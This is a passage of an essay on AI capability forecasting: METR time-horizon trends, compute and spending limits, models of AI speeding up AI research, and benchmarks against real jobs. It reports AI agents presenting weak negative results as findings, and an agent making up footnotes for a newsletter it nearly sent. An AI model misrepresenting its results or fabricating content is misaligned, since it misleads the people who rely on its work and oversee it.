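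That is a good objection to a particular date. But a list of forecasts that predicted a trend's end too early is one-sided evidence about how often trends continue, since a critic could easily list forecasts that predicted the end too late.

### Curves that fit equally well

A more technical reply, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, should trouble both camps. It reanalysed the results on METR's enlarged suite with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, whereas this method lets their difficulty vary. The analysis then tried four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. Ability here corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability is an exponential in the horizon.

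All four fitted about equally well, including when predicting results left out of the fit. Their forecasts did not agree.

| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

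The forecasts in the first and third rows differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon, which some timeline models treat as the point where AI can fully automate programming. The choice of shape therefore matters more the further ahead one looks. A METR researcher replied that the older models, back to GPT-2, would probably favour the exponential or a slightly faster power law. Adding those models left the scores still too close to show which shape fits best. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data had almost no influence on that date.

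There is some evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, but it depends heavily on the measure used. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared exponential and hyperbolic fits using a score that penalises extra parameters. For METR's 50% horizon, the two were nearly even, with weights of 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. The post then defined a different horizon, the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the weights were 0.99 for the hyperbola and 0.01 for the exponential.

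An infinite value can make sense on this second measure because people also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI whose reliability declines no faster than theirs could outperform them at every length. But METR says its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, which makes them easier to beat. According to the post, its scores also change considerably depending on which early models it includes.

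The choice of unit also affects the trend. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve instead and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the fast growth in time horizons in those years may reflect the scale more than improvement in the models. Growth since early 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

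Forecasts have been both too high and too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and another user pointed out that staying on the curve would now take a model almost ten times better within months. No such model came by December, though Mythos Preview reached between three and four hours in April 2026. A forecast based on a steadier exponential was too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes this forecast, made in January 2026, which started from the long-run doubling time and allowed for some speed-up. Its median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and by November the best models were near the forecast's 80th percentile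 of 40 hours.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A field can keep improving even if each technology in it has a ceiling. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, and each levels off at ten times the limit of the last. The field's overall capability then grows tenfold every two years, doubling about every seven months. On a logarithmic chart, this growth looks like a straight line with slight ripples, and errors of a factor of two would hide most of the ripples.

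Alexander uses the world airspeed record as an example. Jets replaced propeller aircraft as they approached their limit, and the record kept rising through three or four generations of technology. It then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. Someone who studied only propellers would have predicted this plateau far too early, but they would have missed it if they had looked only at the record's past growth.

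Ge and colleagues proved that when several technologies follow S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, the product of those curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last. With three technologies of equal steepness, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero. Growth from a fixed set of such technologies can slow down but cannot speed up. METR's trend sped up in 2024, so something new must have begun to contribute. The formula fitted to the METR data allows for this, because the "1 +" in front of reasoning lets that ability start from zero.

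That acceleration is the best evidence in the AI data for stacked curves. *METR Time Horizons* noted that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Two measures built from different tests are unlikely to speed up at the same time by chance. The post attributed the speed-up to a new style of training and tentatively predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as that method ran out of easy gains. METR's November figures, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, show no such slowdown yet.

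Even if progress slows, the gains already made will remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Marcus is more sceptical. He credits much of the progress of early 2026 to added tools, such as code interpreters, and concludes that it does not guarantee that larger language models will keep improving. If the trend is a stack of successive methods, he is right that no single method can guarantee it, because it depends on the next one arriving in time.

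### Gott's rule for a trend of unknown cause

Someone who claims to know nothing about why a trend exists can still put odds on its survival. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for this. If a trend has lasted T years, then

P(it lasts at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

The rule assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more exactly when that fraction is no more than T/(T + t). Since the fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is also T/(T + t).

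In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander calls a version of this rule Lindy's law and illustrates it with geysers. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago may well erupt within the hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago almost certainly won't. He then applies the rule to AI, dating the trend from 2019. For T = 7, the chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance of at least seven more is 7/14, or 50%, so the median remaining duration is seven years. The chance of at least 20 more is 26%. The mean is infinite because the rule gives a small probability to extremely long durations.

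These odds are higher than many people would guess. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about 11-fold in two more years and about 4,000-fold in seven.

The chance that the trend continues depends on its start date, which Alexander concedes is arbitrary. Dating the trend from the first GPT model, which he places in 2017, raises the chance of two more years to 82%. The chance falls to about 60% if the trend starts with the acceleration at the start of 2024, which is arguably the relevant start date for anyone extending the recent doubling time.

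We may also not be observing AI trends at a random point in their course. People began paying attention to them because progress had become dramatic, and interest in a boom tends to peak at a particular stage. If that stage is usually late, the rule, which assumes a random point, overestimates how long the trends will continue. There is no obvious way to check this for AI, since nobody has a sample of comparable trends that have ended.

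The more basic objection, which Alexander also acknowledges, is that the rule requires forecasters to know nothing but the age of the trend, and they also know roughly how many chips companies can buy and what data centres cost. Someone who has read the sign on the geyser should ignore it if they also know that engineers are about to cap the geyser. The rule is most useful as a check on unsupported claims. Someone who is confident that progress will stop within two years is claiming to know more than the age of the trend, and should be able to say what else they know.

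It also predicts only that a trend will end, not whether progress will then speed up or slow down. A trend of doubling every seven months would end if capability began doubling every four months or if it reached a plateau.

### What would count as a break

A single disappointing model would not be a break in the trend, because both the trend line and a new reading can be wrong by about a factor of two. A gap of a factor of four is therefore a reasonable threshold. If the best horizon stopped growing altogether, it would take a little over seven months to fall that far behind a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. If the doubling time instead lengthened to seven months, it would take about 15 months.

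The test must also still contain many tasks that the models fail, because otherwise results can level off while the models keep improving. Comparing several measures helps to avoid the opposite mistake of overstating a gain. According to Metavert, Opus 4.6 doubled the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, from about six hours to 12, but raised the 80% horizon only from 66 minutes to 70. The two horizons had usually moved together, which suggests that much of the apparent jump in the 50% horizon was noise.

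A lasting change of speed also has to be distinguished from a one-off jump. After a jump, later models follow a line parallel to the old one, whereas after a change of speed they pull steadily further away from it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that public models alone did not settle the question in 2026, because they were compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's unreleased models fitted a steeper line better. They are part of the evidence for METR's estimate that the company's progress has nearly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. This acceleration is the best-documented break in trend so far.

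The trend can be checked over the next year. Starting from a task length of one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would give about ten working weeks by November 2027. If the best model then reaches less than two and a half weeks, on a test with plenty of harder tasks left, the trend has broken downwards. A result above 40 weeks would break it upwards. A slowdown to seven-month doublings would give about three and a third weeks, and forecasters could not be sure of it until early 2028.

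## What drives the trend and what could slow it

A capability trend lasts only as long as its causes do. AI developers improve their systems mainly by using more computing power, or "compute", and by finding better methods. Training compute is used to build a model, and running compute is used whenever the model operates, for example when an agent works through a long task. A better method acts like extra compute because it gets the same result from fewer calculations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) therefore multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the methods to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

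### How fast the inputs are growing

Money pays for most of the other drivers of the trend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, without either company's growth rate having to increase. Three years at the eightfold rate would multiply revenue by 512, so that rate can't last long.

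| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 5 times | Epoch AI, trend since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips | about 3.3 times | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about 1.6 times | company plans of February 2026, compared with 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | about 1.35 times | Epoch AI, long-run trend |
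| Power for the largest training runs | about 2.2 times | Epoch AI, long-run trend |
| Efficiency of training methods | about 3 times | Epoch AI, 2024 |

The last figure is the least certain, and anything from about two to five times would be compatible with the data behind it.

Chips and power limit how quickly developers can turn money into compute. A new chip factory takes several years to build, so output can't rise quickly when orders surge. If the largest training run used one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the power used by the largest run grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach about 23 gigawatts after four years, nearly 5% of average electricity use in the United States. Developers can spread a run over several sites, which makes the power easier to find but doesn't reduce the total needed.

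Training data is also limited, because people write only so much. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets the models generate much of their own training material. This probably helps explain why progress has been so fast in mathematics and programming.

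Research labour is the hardest input to measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate the change in a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, but in every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

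### How long spending can keep growing

Investment in AI can outgrow the economy for a while, but its share of the economy has a ceiling. If the share is s₀ now, investment grows at rate g and the economy at rate w, the share reaches a limit s* after

n = ln(s*/s₀) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + w)) years

The four companies in the table planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, roughly 60% more than the year before. World output is about $120 trillion and US output about $32 trillion. Suppose both grow by 5% a year, including inflation, while the spending keeps growing by 60%.

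| Year | Spending | Share of world GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.65 trillion | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% | 5% |
| 2030 | $4.3 trillion | 2.9% | 11% |
| 2031 | $6.8 trillion | 4.4% | 17% |
| 2032 | $10.9 trillion | 6.8% | 25% |

At the peak of Britain's railway boom in 1847, railway construction took about 7% of the country's GDP. If AI spending keeps growing at its present rate, it would pass that share of US GDP in 2029. World GDP is arguably the better yardstick, because AI companies can raise money and build abroad. AI spending would reach 5% of world GDP around late 2031. Since the world invests about a quarter of its output, AI would then account for about a fifth of all investment. Present growth can therefore continue for perhaps three to five years.

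The $650 billion starting figure is rough because it includes some spending on warehouses and ordinary servers and leaves out other companies' AI spending. But if the true figure were twice as large, the limit would arrive only about 20 months sooner. The error could be larger if AI made GDP grow much faster, because the same share of GDP would then buy far more.

Compute growth would slow sharply but not stop once spending reached its limit and grew only as fast as GDP. With spending up 60% a year and chips giving 35% more performance per dollar each year, the amount of compute bought grows 2.2-fold a year, doubling every 11 months. At the limit, it would grow 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years.

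The largest training runs have grown even faster than chip purchases, partly because developers gave them a larger share of their chips and ran them for longer. Neither can increase indefinitely. If training compute eventually grows 1.4-fold a year and methods still improve threefold, effective compute will grow about 4.3-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is a little over half the present speed on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of time horizons requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to nearly seven. The slowdown would be worse if researchers also found fewer new methods because they had less compute for experiments, and milder if AI took over more of their work.

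### When AI improves AI

Better AI can help to find the methods that make the next AI better. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. A simple model describes it as

g = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how much harder progress gets as the software improves. The return on research, r = λ/β, is the number of times S doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort.

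Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in line with S and the growth rate becomes

g = c · S^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling time of 12 months.

| Return on research, r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
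| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

In the top row, every later doubling falls within the first 41 months, no matter how many there are. The formula must break down before then because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but software could improve a great deal before that happens.

The condition is stricter when experiments are included, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, R is the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Better software multiplies only the labour, so with a fixed stock of chips the loop speeds up only if r is above 2. An r of 1.5 would therefore be too low for a runaway, though it would be enough in the simpler version.

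In practice the stock of chips is growing, which allows a third possibility. When r = 1 and labour and experiments are equally important, efficiency grows as fast as compute if the human research staff does too. If AI then replaces the staff, and extra chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments, efficiency eventually grows at twice the rate of compute and continues at that rate. AI can make progress permanently faster without making it continually accelerate, so evidence that progress has doubled in speed doesn't show that a runaway has begun.

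Nobody has measured r well. Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. An experiment could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop is operating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use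 of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty about the method.

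The estimate depends partly on three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate had been about 1.7 without the newest data. Some of the change may also be a single jump. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at the first Mythos model and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which also fitted the points well.

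METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours notes that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

Large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning could also explain both. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their speed-up may be the same one-off change arriving later. The faster pace can last, as OpenAI's did. This explanation fits METR's finding that the acceleration is only 1.4 times when it includes every developer's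 models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

OpenAI also uses agents heavily in its research. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress in OpenAI's models should therefore speed up a second time, whereas it would not necessarily do so if Anthropic was catching up.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative, including its estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would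 give competitors a plan for going faster. That motive is reasonable, but the 80% figure still rests on METR's judgement.

The judgement carries some weight because METR's researchers had expected otherwise. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since research has diminishing returns and much of progress depends on compute. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

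METR also set out how it could be wrong. The acceleration could be smaller than it thinks because:

- the index measures tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest;
- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which flatters any later period;
- causes other than AI may matter more than METR allowed.

Future gains could be larger because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, AI is still taking over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

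The estimate also matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy requires extra precautions once AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company judged that it had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.

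### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that training compute did not grow any faster, so better methods had to supply the whole acceleration. If methods used to contribute half of progress, their contribution must have tripled for the total to double. If they used to contribute two-thirds, it must have grown by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much progress sped up and how much of that was due to AI.

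Researchers also need compute for experiments, and that did not suddenly triple. If labour and experiments are equally important, multiplying the output of new methods by two to three takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the required increase in labour may now be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The agreement is weak support for that number. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Kwa's "more than twofold" fits a threefold gain as well as a tenfold one.

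Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the simple model above, whether the acceleration compounds depends on the return on research, which cannot be inferred from the doubling alone.

### What agents achieve without researchers

How well AI does research by itself depends on whether a computer can check the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have beaten human experts at several tasks with a single number to improve, such as the speed of training a small language model. Automatic scoring makes such tests objective, repeatable and cheap to run on a large scale, but it also limits them to work whose success can be measured by one number.

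Much AI research has no such number, and the agents did far worse on it. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

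The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the human researchers' ideas. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents were weakest at deciding what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction much afterwards. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and none ever recommended acceptance. These systems found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

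Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the model or scaffold was probably not the main cause.

These results are consistent with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. A researcher working with an AI assistant can pick the question and notice when an approach has failed, which are skills the agents lacked. Anthropic's unreleased models are also probably better than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested.

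The results make a tenfold gain in labour harder to believe. If choosing questions and judging results used to take a fifth of a researcher's time and still happens at human speed, the researcher can work at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. A tenfold gain requires that share to be under a tenth. Either these tasks take up less of the work than most researchers would guess, AI already helps with them, or the true gain is less than tenfold.

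Better data on individual tasks would help decide between these. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each, from 0 to 5. If the ratings for choosing questions and interpreting results begin to rise, the human share of the work will no longer be much of a limit.

### Deliberate slowing

Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to do so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express. METR's data run to the end of October and show no slowdown at Anthropic, but they cover only seven weeks after the call, which is too short a time to see one.

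A forecaster can treat a slowdown as a separate branch, with its own probability, starting date, strength and length. Suppose AI will reach some milestone in 24 months at the present pace, and an agreement would halve that pace for one year. The milestone would then arrive in 30 months. If the agreement has a 30% chance of happening, the average delay is only 1.8 months, but the actual delay would be either zero or six months. Publishing the forecast for each branch, along with the probability of the agreement, is therefore more useful than publishing the average.

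Governments are more likely to intervene if AI is improving alarmingly fast or has caused a serious accident, so intervention would mostly delay the earliest arrival dates. Forecasters who treat intervention as equally likely at any pace of progress will give those dates too much weight.

A limit on one part of AI development can leave other parts free to advance. A cap on training compute would still let researchers find better methods, and could push them to do so. A delay in releasing models would flatten the trend the public sees while companies kept using better models in their own research. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time and proposed this as a measure for pacing. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text, and pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the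 model learns to predict text. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still advance quickly through reasoning training, which comes later.

Deliberate slowing would also make the trend harder to test. Suppose that in 2027 time horizons fell well behind a trend of doubling every 3.6 months. If a shortage of ideas, money or power were the cause, that would be evidence that capability is approaching a ceiling. But the cause could also be that companies had kept a promise to slow down, which would not be evidence of a ceiling, and progress could speed up again as soon as the promise lapsed.

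## From test results to paid work

The capability trend is a trend in test results. Even if it continues for years, how far it reaches into the economy also depends on how well those results carry over to jobs, and so far they carry over unevenly. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the same model ordinary tasks from their workplace, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. Its output met 65% of the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and they would have rejected or sent back every piece.

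### What test tasks leave out

METR's researchers listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes the list when criticising their research. A program scores every answer, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to manage a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins its work. Its surroundings change only when it changes them.

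Even a routine office task can lack these protections. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt in February to have an AI agent copy a finished article into a newsletter platform. The agent made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers. Agents have since become better at operating a screen, but a wrong click can still do as much harm.

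METR also scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors based on such differences, leaving out tasks that take a person less than a minute. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. But the figure describes models from early 2025, and Kwa, West and colleagues found that success was rising about as fast on the messier half as on the rest. Messiness seems to delay success more than prevent it. A better reason for caution is that a program scores even the messier tasks, so we can't learn much from either half about work that a program can't score.

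Jobs also depend on knowledge that isn't in any set of instructions. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside professionals. An AI that can do five hours of an outsider's work may therefore save an insider only 17 minutes to an hour.

Developers also train their models on problems that a computer can check, so a new test with automatic scoring will tend to overstate AI's abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the training problems. METR considers this hard to achieve.

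### The tests closest to paid work

A few groups have accepted slower and more expensive grading in exchange for realism. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks that take a person about seven hours on average, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

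That does not mean AI could do 74% of the work in those occupations. Each task starts after somebody has decided what to produce and gathered the files, and the AI gets one set of instructions and can't ask questions. In about 5% of the tasks, it has to write as if it were an earlier date, so it can look up what happened next. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly, people would mostly shift from doing tasks to delegating and checking them.

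Another test, APEX-Agents, gives the AI a folder cluttered with duplicate files and unrelated projects. Its tasks take people about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. The clutter is probably not the only reason for the low score, since the test's makers also adjusted the tasks to be hard for AI.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses only real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

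When the index appeared in late 2025, the best automation rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Part of the rise came from better equipment. The first evaluations gave each AI one hour and little of the relevant software, while the July ones allowed 24 hours, supplied over 30 professional applications and added a second AI to criticise each draft. The models must also have improved, because Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same set-up, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

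Longer RLI projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, as in some of the domains METR examined, so time horizons don't extend to remote work in general. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe a short piece of music. The length of a freelance job is therefore a poor guide to whether AI will take it over next.

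For software, the most demanding test is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task, writing down what a change must do for them to accept it. A solution that misses any requirement marked "blocking" scores zero. The instructions leave many requirements unstated. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the user mentions only one, a good programmer fixes both.

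This kind of grading makes a large difference. On its release in June 2026, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which also uses real programming tasks, but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, as The Decoder reported. By October the best models had passed 50%, and Cognition replaced the test with a harder one whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between them grew from about 10 points to 28, so models that look similar on an easier test can differ greatly on larger, less fully specified work.

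In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% on the new version, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The share of its changes that a maintainer would accept, meaning those that meet every blocking requirement, must be at least 49% and is probably somewhat higher, because these changes can still lose marks on other points.

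Companies can also build such tests from their own work. The data company Snowflake took 65 changes that its engineers had already made and gave AI agents the earlier code with a description of what to build. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries. Snowflake checked each attempt with hidden tests that came with the original change. An engineer building something new has no such tests and would have to read all three attempts to find a good one.

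Hong and colleagues' office tasks are the least tidy of all, and the results suggest that the remaining difficulty lies in picking up a style from examples and making judgements, where models did worse than on coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 drew a graph too crowded to make its point, although it had seen many of Epoch's own charts. But it usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. In a November update, none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). One workplace is a small sample, and researchers who write about AI for a living may be unusually demanding.

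### Trials with working programmers

All of these tests measure what AI can do alone, while METR's randomised trials measure whether it helps people who already know their work. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

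METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

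METR thinks these figures are probably too low and no longer trusts the design. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

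*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Leaving out such tasks would therefore lower the average, as METR suspected. But developers came nowhere near doubling their speed on the tasks they submitted, so a very large average gain would have to come almost entirely from the work they held back.

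People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may save a week of work, even if the dashboard is worth very little.

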